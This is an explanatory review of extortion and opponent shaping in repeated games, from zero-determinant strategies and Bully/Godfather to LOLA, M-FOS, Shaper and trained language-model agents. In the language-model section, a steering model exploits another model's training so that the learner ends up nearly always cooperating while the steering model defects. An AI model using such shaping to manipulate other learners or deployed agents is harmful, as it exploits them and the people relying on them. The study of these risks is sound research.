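The leader loses more with larger budgets because the follower's distorted actions also harm it directly, and this harm eventually outweighs the benefit of a better estimate. If the leader's payoff depends more on the follower's action, manipulation may hurt the leader from the start. Even in the favourable case, the improvement is less than 0.3%.

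The leader could gain far more by switching to a better learning rule. Güçlü and colleagues propose one that averages all past observations and corrects for the bias. Without manipulation, the leader's total loss under this rule grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round goes to zero. Under the crude rule, it keeps losing about 0.146 per round. They also prove that no learning rule can protect the leader completely. For some types, the leader's total loss must grow at least in proportion to the follower's total budget, as long as that budget is no larger than the number of rounds.

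## Do extortion and generosity leave a partner better or worse off in the prisoner's dilemma?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a best-responding partner defects against any fixed mixture of actions. A steering player can sometimes get the partner to cooperate by basing each move on the partner's previous one, if the partner can learn how its own moves affect the replies.

### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested one strategy of each kind against learning algorithms. Bully finds the learner's best response to each action Bully could take, then always plays the action that gives Bully the highest payoff given that response. Godfather picks a pair of actions, one for each player, that gives both players more than their security levels. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and after any round in which the learner played the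 other half. After any other round, it plays whatever holds the learner to its security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects. Godfather aims for mutual cooperation and becomes tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

The learners used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. Some of them also remembered their own previous action. Each game lasted 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the leader's score over the last 5,000. Because the learner departs from its preferred action in about 5% of rounds, we can work out its payoff too. For a learner with memory, the averages are:

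| Game | Against a learner of the same kind | Against Bully | Against Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 0.95 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 1.48 | 2.95 |
| Stag hunt | 1.66 | 2.95 | 2.81 |

Their chicken and stag hunt use slightly different payoffs from the versions above, but mutual cooperation again gives each player 3 in every game. Bully hurts the learner in chicken and helps it in the stag hunt, as other fixed commitments do. Godfather helps the learner in all three games, though only slightly in chicken, where two such learners mostly cooperate anyway.

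Godfather punishes a defection one round later. A learner that defects once gains 2 in that round, then loses 3 in the next if it goes back to cooperating while Godfather defects. A learner that remembers its last action can connect the loss to the defection. A learner without that memory usually stays close to mutual defection, and Godfather averages only 1.38 against it. No-regret learners also end up defecting against Godfather, as they do against each other.

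### Extortion

Godfather splits the gains from cooperation equally. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a steering player can enforce an unequal split with a memory-one strategy, a rule whose chance of cooperating depends only on what both players did in the previous round. They call a memory-one strategy zero-determinant if it forces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. With our payoffs, an extortionate strategy forces the relation

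$$\text{own payoff}-1 \;=\; k\,(\text{partner's payoff}-1), \qquad k>1.$$

For every unit the learner gains over mutual defection, the extortioner gains k. One way to enforce this with k = 3 is:

| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff − 1 | Learner's payoff − 1 | Extortioner's minus 3 × learner's | Chance that extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
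| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. The fourth column divided by 26 is therefore the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a whole game, these changes can add up to at most 1 in either direction, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. In a game of T rounds, the expected average of the fourth column must then lie within 26/T of zero, or 0.026 if T is 1,000. The relation the extortioner wants holds exactly when this average is zero.

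The learner's strategy plays no part in this argument, so the learner cannot escape by remembering more rounds or changing its strategy quickly. Press and Dyson prove both points separately. Their main proof writes the payoffs as determinants, one of which the steering player's strategy sets to zero. But the argument assumes that all rounds count equally. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, describe the theory as still incomplete for games that discount later rounds, nonlinear payoff relations and strategies with long memories.

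The learner can only choose where on the line the two players end up, and it does best by always cooperating. Suppose the extortioner then cooperates in a share x of rounds. It stops cooperating after 2/13 of those rounds and resumes after 7/26 of the others, and the two flows must balance:

$$\frac{2}{13}\,x=\frac{7}{26}\,(1-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{7}{11}.$$

The learner and the extortioner both cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds and earn 3 each. In the rest, the extortioner defects and earns 5 while the learner cooperates and earns 0. The learner therefore averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73.

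| Compared with | Extortioner | Learner | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | +2.73 | +0.91 | +3.64 |
| Mutual cooperation | +0.73 | −1.09 | −0.36 |

All four reference points equal 1 in this game, and a learner that gives in to extortion earns more than that. It still earns less than it would under mutual cooperation, and the extortioner gains only two thirds of what the learner loses.

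For any k, a learner that always cooperates and the extortioner earn

$$\text{learner}=\frac{12+3k}{2+3k}, \qquad \text{extortioner}=\frac{2+13k}{2+3k}.$$

If k is 1, the rule can be tit-for-tat and both earn 3. As k grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 13/3 and the learner's approaches 1, so the learner has almost no reason to cooperate.

The same method can fix the learner's payoff at any level from 1 to 3. For example, a steering player can cooperate with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.7 after cooperating alone, 0.2 after defecting alone and 0.1 after mutual defection. If the learner always cooperates, the steering player cooperates in two thirds of rounds and the learner averages 2. If the learner always defects, the steering player cooperates in a quarter of rounds and the learner still averages 2. The learner therefore has no reason to prefer either action, so the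 rule controls its payoff without steering its play. Press and Dyson also show that a player cannot fix its own payoff this way.

### Does the learner give in?

An extortionate rule works on a learner that adjusts its whole strategy and judges each adjustment by its long-run payoff. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with k = 5. The learner changed its own memory-one strategy in small steps, each of which raised its payoff. They repeated the simulation under ten different assumptions about which parts of the strategy were easiest to change. Each time, the learner ended up cooperating fully and earned about 1.59, while the extortioner earned about 3.94.

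Chen and Zinger later proved that this always happens in a large class of prisoner's dilemmas, which Press and Dyson had not done. According to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021), their proof requires the combined payoff when only one player cooperates to be strictly between the combined payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Our payoffs meet this condition, since 5 lies between 2 and 6. The proof covers every zero-determinant strategy that makes the two players' payoffs rise together, so it applies to generous strategies as well as extortionate ones.

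A similar result appears in a quantity duopoly, a setting where a fixed commitment hurts the follower. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) simulates a firm using a fixed rule that forces a linear relation between its profit and its rival's. The rival seeks higher profit by adjusting one response probability at a time, by 0.001. Its profit rises as it learns, and it ends up choosing the cooperative output.

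Extortion can leave both players worse off than mutual defection if cooperating alone lowers their combined payoff below that of mutual defection. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, study a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone −3. When an extortioner with k = 2 plays a partner who uses "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last action after a good result and switches after a bad one, the partner averages about −0.23 and the extortioner −0.45. The extortioner's rule still holds, but with both payoffs below mutual defection, it puts the extortioner twice as far below as its partner.

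### Generosity

Extortion measures each player's gain from mutual defection. A generous strategy instead measures each player's shortfall from mutual cooperation, as Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define it. With our payoffs, the relation is

$$3-\text{own payoff} \;=\; k\,(3-\text{partner's payoff}), \qquad k>1.$$

If the partner always cooperates, both players earn 3. If it doesn't, the generous player bears most of the shortfall. To enforce k = 3, a generous player can always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and cooperate with probability 13/22 after cooperating alone, 1/2 after defecting alone and 2/11 after mutual defection. Against a partner that always defects, the generous player cooperates in 4/13 of the rounds. The partner then averages 2.23 and the generous player 0.69, less than its security level.

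The partner gains 0.77 by switching from always defecting to always cooperating. Against the extortioner with k = 3, the same switch gains it 0.91. The extortioner therefore gives its partner the stronger incentive to cooperate, even though the partner earns less against the extortioner whether it always defects or always cooperates.

A steering player that cares only about its own payoff would prefer extortion against a learner that always gives in, since it earns 3.73 from extortion and 3 from generosity. But this comparison leaves out how strategies do against copies of themselves. Two extortioners end up in mutual defection and earn 1 each, while two generous players earn 3 each. Stewart and Plotkin study populations whose members tend to copy more successful strategies, in a version of the game where cooperating costs a player a fixed amount and gives its partner a larger one. When payoffs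 have only a weak effect on copying, selection cannot favour the replacement of a generous zero-determinant strategy in a population of N if

$$k\le\frac{2N-1}{N+1}.$$

The limit is about 1.97 for 100 players and 1.25 for three. Too much generosity therefore makes a strategy vulnerable, especially in a small population.

Extortioners can also help a population reach cooperation. In simulations from *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013), excluding strategies close to extortion lowered average payoffs at every population size. Among constant defectors, an extortioner earns as much as they do, so it can spread by chance. Unlike constant defectors, extortioners reward a partner that cooperates, which gives more cooperative strategies a chance to take over.

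### Refusing an unfair split

A learner that understands the extortioner's strategy may refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. With k = 3, constant defection lowers the learner's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. The learner may accept this loss in the hope that the extortioner will lower k. If the extortioner will never change its strategy, refusing only lowers the learner's payoff.

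A learner might also refuse to cooperate fully with an extortioner because it dislikes unequal payoffs. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* notes that full cooperation earns the learner the most against both extortionate and generous strategies, but against an extortioner it also leads to the most unequal outcome. In the k = 3 example, the gap between the players is twice the learner's gain over mutual defection, so the learner can close it only by giving up that whole gain. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that people often hold back some cooperation from extortionate programs.

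Chen and Fu took such refusals as their starting point and reversed the roles, so that the partner keeps a fixed strategy and the extortioner adapts. They call the partner's strategy unbending if the extortioner earns less the higher it sets k. An extortioner that wants the highest payoff for itself then lowers k towards 1, where both players earn the same. Unbending strategies include every zero-determinant strategy that makes payoffs rise together and whose line crosses the line of equal payoffs above mutual defection. The generous strategy with k = 3 is one of them. If the extortioner's and the partner's rules each enforce a line, the players end up where the two lines cross:

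| Extortioner's k | Partner always cooperates: extortioner, partner | Partner keeps the generous strategy: extortioner, partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.60, 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.50, 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.43, 1.29 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.38, 1.14 |

The extortioner gains by demanding more from a partner that always cooperates, but loses by demanding more from one that plays the generous strategy. In the second case, the partner has become the steering player and the extortioner is the learner.

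Resistance lowers the partner's payoff until the extortioner responds. While k stays at 3, the partner earns 1.50 per round instead of the 1.91 it would get by cooperating fully. If the extortioner then drops to k = 1, the partner earns 3 per round. Resistance leaves the partner better off overall if the fair period lasts more than three eighths as long as the period of resistance. If the extortioner never adapts, the partner would have done better to cooperate fully.

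Chen and Fu also consider adapting players that can choose any response to the partner's last move, not just extortionate ones. In the game they use here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. Against unbending zero-determinant strategies, such a player always learns to cooperate after its partner cooperates. If the partner's strategy is generous, both end up cooperating fully. If the payoff line that the partner's strategy enforces crosses the line of equal payoffs below mutual cooperation, the adapting player learns to cooperate in every round, but the partner still defects in some of them. Against some other unbending strategies, the adapting player may learn to always defect if it starts out uncooperative enough.

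When both players adapt, the outcome depends partly on how quickly each does so. A player that responds to every immediate improvement can lose influence over the other. Chen and Fu find that unbending players can learn quickly and still bring about fair cooperation, as long as they stay partly unbending. They also acknowledge that a player may find it hard to recognise extortion from a short history with a stranger, and may stop resisting too soon because giving in brings a higher payoff at the time. Littman and Stone suggest that a learner facing threats could instead convince the leader that the learner cannot recognise the effects of its own actions well enough to be worth threatening. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that convinces the leader strategy Godfather of this may also miss out on mutual cooperation.

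## What do trained shaping agents do to an ordinary learner's payoff?

In opponent shaping, researchers train the steering player instead of deriving its strategy from algebra, as Press and Dyson did with extortion, or writing it by hand, as Littman and Stone did with Godfather. The steering player has to find out during training how its play changes the partner's learning. The partner is usually a naive learner, which changes its strategy in small steps, each in the direction that would raise its payoff fastest if the other player's strategy stayed the same.

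### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the steering player's and the learner's strategies, and V¹ and V² their expected payoffs. A naive learner with step size η changes its strategy by

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

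where ∇ stands for the direction of fastest increase. Instead of maximising its payoff against the learner's current strategy, LOLA maximises its payoff after this step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\;\approx\;V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The learner's step depends on θ¹, so the steering player can influence it. LOLA therefore moves θ¹ in the direction

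$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

A naive learner would follow only the first term. The second term multiplies how much the steering player gains from a change in the learner's strategy by how much the steering player can alter that change. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes this shaping from anticipating the learner's next strategy and adjusting to it. Foerster and colleagues include the shaping in their update but omit the anticipation.

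The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 shows what the second term does. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability q whatever happened before, while the steering player cooperates with probability x after the learner has cooperated and y after it has defected. All three start at 1/2. The steering player does not yet react to the learner, so the learner would gain by cooperating less. If the steering player raises x, cooperation becomes more attractive to the learner, and if it raises y, cooperation becomes less attractive. With η at 0.1, the two terms are:

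| | Naive term | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after cooperation (x) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| Cooperation after defection (y) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

Two naive learners would both drift towards defection. With the shaping term, the steering player moves towards tit-for-tat. If it expected the learner to take much smaller steps (η below about 0.07), it would lower x as well.

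In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Two naive learners average −1.99 each. When LOLA steers a naive learner, LOLA averages −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Compared with the average for two naive learners, LOLA gains 0.71 and the learner gains 0.45, though the learner still gets 0.54 less than it would from mutual cooperation.

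In its basic form, LOLA requires the learner's current strategy, payoffs and learning rule. It can estimate the strategy from the learner's moves, but this makes it less reliable. It also assumes a naive partner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that the calculation is inconsistent against any other kind of learner. A more basic limit is that LOLA looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan a sacrifice that brings a gain only after fifty of the learner's updates.

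### Training over whole learning runs

Chris Lu and colleagues removed this limit in 2022 with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, which treats the learner's whole learning run as one long game. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified it into a method called Shaper. Both train the steering player in two nested loops:

1. A new learner starts with a fresh strategy.
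2. The two players play an episode, for example 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.
3. The learner updates its strategy to earn more in an episode like the last one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the trial ends, for example after 100 episodes.
5. The training algorithm updates the steering player once, to raise its total payoff over the trial, and a new trial begins.

The outer loop maximises $\sum_e J_e$, where $J_e$ is the steering player's payoff in episode e, while the learner considers one episode at a time. Cooperating in early episodes is therefore worthwhile for the steering player if its effect on the learner raises the steering player's later payoffs enough. The steering player does not need a formula for the learner's updates, because it repeatedly encounters their results during training. Khan and colleagues use evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered versions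 of the steering player and move towards those that score well.

The steering player can adapt between its own updates only through memory. It needs to remember earlier rounds of the current episode to reward or punish the learner's moves, and earlier episodes to see how the learner is changing. M-FOS divides this work between two networks, one of which chooses how the other will play. Shaper uses a single network whose memory lasts for the whole trial. Khan and colleagues also tested the Good Shepherd, a related method that remembers only the previous round.

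They trained each method in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, and then tested it against 20 new naive learners:

| Steering player | Its payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 |

The Good Shepherd makes both players better off. M-FOS and Shaper push the learner below its security level of −2. Shaper's results match a game in which the learner always cooperates and Shaper defects nine times out of ten. Compared with mutual defection, Shaper gains 1.9 per round and the learner loses 0.8, so their combined payoff still rises.

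A learner that gives in to a fixed extortionate strategy still earns more than under mutual defection, but a trained steering player can change its strategy after the learner has started cooperating. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rule that adjusts the steering player's strategy after every match of 20 rounds, using only its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. The payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1 again. Both players begin by cooperating in about half the rounds, but by the end of 50 matches the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and the steering player in 16.4%. These rates imply payoffs of about 4.4 for the steering player and 0.6 for the learner, which could have guaranteed itself 1.

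Lee and colleagues then replayed the runs with the steering player using its final strategy from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final strategy exploits a partner that already cooperates but doesn't get a partner to cooperate, so the steering player has to build up mutual cooperation before withdrawing its own.

The learner may stay put partly because its updates get smaller as its strategy becomes more extreme. The naive learner in these tests adjusts the log-odds of cooperating, and the effect of a change in log-odds is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is its probability of cooperating. That product is 0.25 when the learner cooperates half the time and about 0.01 when it cooperates 99% of the time, so the same incentive to defect moves it about 25 times more slowly. Naive learning lacks a no-regret guarantee, which would rule out a lasting loss of this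 kind.

The losses can be even larger in matching pennies, where the learner could guarantee itself 0 by choosing at random. Shaper averages 0.9 there and the learner −0.9. Some of Shaper's gain comes from reacting faster than Khan and colleagues' learner, which keeps the same strategy for an entire episode. A partner with memory can work out that strategy and beat it for the rest of the episode. The Good Shepherd lacks the memory to do this and averages 0. A penalty kicker gained only about 0.005 per kick against a goalkeeper using exponential weights, because the goalkeeper adjusted after each kick and stayed close to random.

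### When the dilemma moves to a grid

Khan and colleagues also built a prisoner's dilemma into an 8 × 8 grid. The players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and one can fire a beam at the other once the other has a coin. Both then receive the payoffs of a dilemma in which each cooperates with a probability equal to its share of cooperate coins. A second grid world, the Coin Game, pays a player 1 for any coin it picks up but costs the partner 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. Average payoffs per episode against a naive learner, with the steering player first, were:

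| | Dilemma on a grid | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 5.56, 5.56 | 0.47, 0.26 |
| M-FOS | 15.49, 23.88 | 3.13, 2.27 |
| Shaper | 22.44, 21.49 | 4.63, −3.35 |

In the grid dilemma, the learner earns about four times as much with either method as with another naive learner. With M-FOS, it earns more than the steering player, as the follower does in the price duopoly.

Shaper raises the learner's payoff here partly by limiting its choices. In the first 20 or so episodes, Shaper picks up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, leaving the learner with cooperate coins. The learner is then rewarded for meeting Shaper with a cooperative mix of coins, and learns to collect such a mix. Eventually about 60% of the learner's coins and 40% of Shaper's are cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for two naive learners. In the ordinary repeated game, where neither player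 can take away the other's option to defect, the same method leaves the learner worse off than under mutual defection.

Khan and colleagues conclude that shaping tends to produce better joint outcomes in grid worlds with long horizons and actions that take several moves. Their evidence for this is a single game, because the other long-horizon grid game they tested is zero-sum. The Coin Game points both ways. M-FOS and Shaper both maximise their own payoff against the same kind of learner, but the learner gains with M-FOS and loses heavily with Shaper. (Khan and colleagues consider the Coin Game a poor test, since the positions on the grid often reveal what the players have just done, and a skilled player can grab the coins before a beginner reaches them. They changed what the players see to reduce the second problem.)

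### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applies the two-level loop to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. In each round, each model received a description of the game and answered with a single letter, such as C or D. A model that gave any other answer received a penalty, and the analysis excludes those rounds.

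The learner's prompt also contained both players' last moves. After every episode of 20 rounds, the learner updated its weights with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely if they led to a higher payoff than expected. The steering player's prompt also included a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far in the trial. The steering player updated its weights only after five episodes, to raise its total payoff over all of them. Training ran for 200 to 300 of these cycles, with five games in parallel. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated each steering experiment with five random seeds, then had each trained pair play 100 games.

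Their dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. In their version of chicken, both get 2 if both yield and −5 if they crash, while going straight against a partner who yields gives 3 and 1. The average payoffs per round, steering player first, were:

| | Two ordinary learners | Steering player and learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
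| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ends up almost always cooperating while the steering player almost always defects. The learner earns 0.90 less per round than it would from mutual defection. The steering player averages 3.96 per round, more than extortion with a fixed strategy could earn. An extortioner has to let a fully cooperative partner earn at least 1 per round, so it must cooperate in at least a third of rounds, which caps its average at 3.67. During training, the steering player first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually.

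The learner's loss in chicken depends on which equilibrium it would have reached without steering. Unsteered runs each settled on one of the two equilibria, so the average of 2 combines runs where a player got about 3 with runs where it got about 1. Steering always produced the equilibrium that gives the learner 1, which costs the learner about 2 per round if it would otherwise have reached the better one, and nothing if not. On average, the steering player gains about what the learner loses. The same is true by definition in matching pennies, where the learner loses nearly every round.

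These results held under several changes. When Garcia Segura and colleagues chose action letters that made the learner cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time at the start, the steering player still averaged at least 3.95 in the dilemma and the learner at most 0.07. Presenting the payoffs as a table weakened the effect, with the steering player averaging 3.50 and the learner 0.53. Listing the actions in reverse order made both models cooperate almost every time at first, and the steering player needed an added incentive to explore before it learned to get a higher payoff. In one of the five runs of chicken with this prompt, it never learned to do so, and both players kept yielding.

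Another control tested whether extra information alone could explain the results. An ordinary learner that received counts of earlier outcomes in the current episode still ended up in mutual defection. In the game of chicken it seemed to gain an advantage, averaging 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, but this came from the models' starting tendencies. When the partner's actions were labeled with different letters, the better-informed player got 1 and its partner got 3. The extra counts were therefore not enough to produce the results. The control does not separate the effect of planning over several episodes from that of learning slowly, and in the main dilemma experiment the steering player's learning rate was a tenth of the learner's.

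The small differences between seeds need careful interpretation because Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the steering player's learning rate and two other settings for each game, largely because training was unstable with the standard values. They also tested each steering player with the learner it had trained with, and trained new steering players for learners with different starting tendencies. Khan and colleagues' tests with new learners are better evidence that a trained steering player can influence a learner it didn't train with.

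### Changing what the steering player wants

Garcia Segura and colleagues then asked whether the same method could help the learner. In a modified dilemma, they raised the steering player's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left everything else unchanged, including the learner's payoffs. The steering player now did best if both cooperated. The researchers also tested a stag hunt in which each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

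| | Steering player's best outcome | Two ordinary learners | Steering player and learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dilemma | Defect on a cooperating learner | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Modified dilemma | Mutual cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

The learner faced the same incentives in both versions of the dilemma and learned to cooperate in both. Its payoff was 0.10 in one and 2.86 in the other because the steering player responded differently to that cooperation. The modified dilemma is therefore evidence that a steering player whose goal is mutual cooperation can get an ordinary learner to cooperate, even though the learner would gain in any single round by defecting.

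The result from the modified game is not evidence that steering players will choose mutual cooperation under the original payoffs. Measured in those payoffs, the steering player in the modified game earns about 3 per round, almost 1 less than it earned by exploiting the learner. A steering player trained on the original payoffs chose exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe the higher payoff in the modified game as something like an intrinsic reward for the outcome that is best overall, so the designer has supplied the goal, and choosing a suitable one takes some thought. They considered rewarding the steering player with the sum of both players' payoffs, but in the equilibrium of a single round, the steering player then cooperates and the learner defects, for a total of 4 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation.

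The stag hunt needed no such change. Without steering, 90% of runs ended with both players hunting hare, although both preferred to hunt stag. With a steering player that cared only about its own payoff, every run ended with both hunting stag, and the learner gained 2.66 per round. This is better evidence that self-interested steering can help a learner, but it applies to games where both players like the same outcome best.

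### Later tests and larger models

Lee and colleagues retested some of the earlier methods, though not with language models. M-FOS matched its original results, while Shaper fell slightly short of its own in the prisoner's dilemma. Their new rule did not shape any other agent in the Coin Game, where it behaved like an ordinary learner. They suspect this is because the version they used there could only shrink an ordinary learning step or reverse its direction.

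Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at steering or harder to steer. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that size protects a model. It tested the Qwen2.5 models in a hide-and-seek game against an opponent that models another agent's learning. The 3-billion-parameter model scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored −13.0 and −16.1. But the comparisons between open models also used different prompts and computing budgets, and hide-and-seek is a different task from resisting a partner that shapes one's training.

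Training may protect a learner more than model size does. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts another shaping method, Advantage Alignment, to train language models that reach mutually beneficial outcomes without being exploitable. The vulnerability that Garcia Segura and colleagues found depends on the learner updating its weights on games with the steering player. They expect it to matter most for deployed agents that keep training on their own interactions, whose partners could influence the training without access to the model.

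## What happens when several players can steer?

The effect of letting both players steer depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who extort each other while they keep learning can end up cooperating. But in games where each player wants the other to give in, two steering players can do far worse than a pair with one steering player and one learner.

### Extortion in both directions

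Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. Each agent is a small neural network that receives the whole history of the current game as input before each move. It played half of its training games against another such agent and half against a partner with a fixed strategy, which was set by randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to work out which kind of partner it faced from the partner's moves.

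The agents ended up cooperating with each other under both training methods tested. One method was advantage actor-critic, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the network learns to predict moves and payoffs, simulates the next 15 rounds, and is more likely to choose moves that do well in the simulation.

Nobody assigned one agent to steer and the other to learn, because each agent does both at different speeds. During a game, it adapts to its partner without any change to the network's weights, which is called in-context learning. Between games, training changes the weights, and can favour strategies that take advantage of how partners adapt. Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by separating the steps:

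1. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies alone. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, getting the frozen agent to cooperate on unequal terms.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each made cooperation pay for the other, so both cooperated more as a game went on, and training then reinforced this.

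The extortioner trained with actor-critic earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen partner, so with these payoffs the partner could earn at most 0.5. The extortioner trained with the predictive method earned about 0.9, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

Two fixed extortioners are stuck at mutual defection because only that outcome satisfies both of their demands. The trained agents can leave it because each responds to the reward the other offers for cooperating.

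Two further tests support this account. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents had little reason to learn to adapt during a game and ended up defecting. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start of each game who their partner was, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy. An agent with this information does not need to learn from its partner's moves, so the partner cannot use those moves to influence it.

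Mutual shaping was less stable with actor-critic training. Two extortioners trained this way first moved towards cooperation when they played each other, but some of the five runs later fell back to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that foundation models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they also adapt in context and train on varied data. Their evidence comes from small networks in one game, where both players gain if both give in.

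### When both players try to lead

Chicken does not have this property, because each driver wants to be the one who goes straight. In *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024), Levi, Lu and colleagues show that many shaping methods, including LOLA, approximate a leader's strategy. A leader counts on its partner to respond, but if both players lead, neither responds.

In Levi and colleagues' version of chicken, both players get 0 if both yield and −100 if they crash. If only one yields, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both players try to lead, each goes straight, expecting the other to yield, and gets −100. A player can guarantee at least −1 by always yielding, so both leaders end up 99 below their security level. Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental if the two players' leader strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt is coincidental because both leaders hunt stag, which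 is an equilibrium.

They propose a repair called a welfare equilibrium. Each player still assumes that its partner will best respond, but it no longer maximises only its own payoff. If $R^1$ and $R^2$ are the two players' payoffs and $y^*(x)$ is the partner's best response to strategy $x$, the player chooses

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\; w\big(R^1(x,y^*(x)),\,R^2(x,y^*(x))\big),$$

where $w$ is a welfare function. If $w$ is the player's own payoff, this is the usual leader's strategy. The egalitarian version sets $w$ to the lower of the two payoffs.

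Suppose an egalitarian player yields with probability $q$. Its partner gets $-(1-q)$ by yielding and $q-100(1-q)$ by going straight, so the partner yields as long as $q$ is at most 0.99. Within this range the partner has the lower payoff, which rises with $q$. Above 0.99 the partner goes straight, and the player's own payoff drops to between −2 and −1. The player therefore yields 99% of the time. If both players do this, they crash about once in 10,000 rounds and average −0.01 each.

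In the earlier version of chicken, with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, the same calculation has an egalitarian player yield half the time:

| | Partner leads for itself | Partner is egalitarian | Partner is an ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player leads for itself** | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 | 4, 1 |
| **Player is egalitarian** | 0.5, 2 | 2, 2 | 3.5, 2 |

(The last entry assumes that the player goes straight very slightly more than half the time, so that the learner prefers to yield.)

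Two egalitarian players get 2 each, compared with 0 for two selfish leaders. But an egalitarian player who meets a selfish leader gets 0.5, which is below its security level of 1. An ordinary learner gains 1 if the player steering it is egalitarian, but the steering player loses 0.5.

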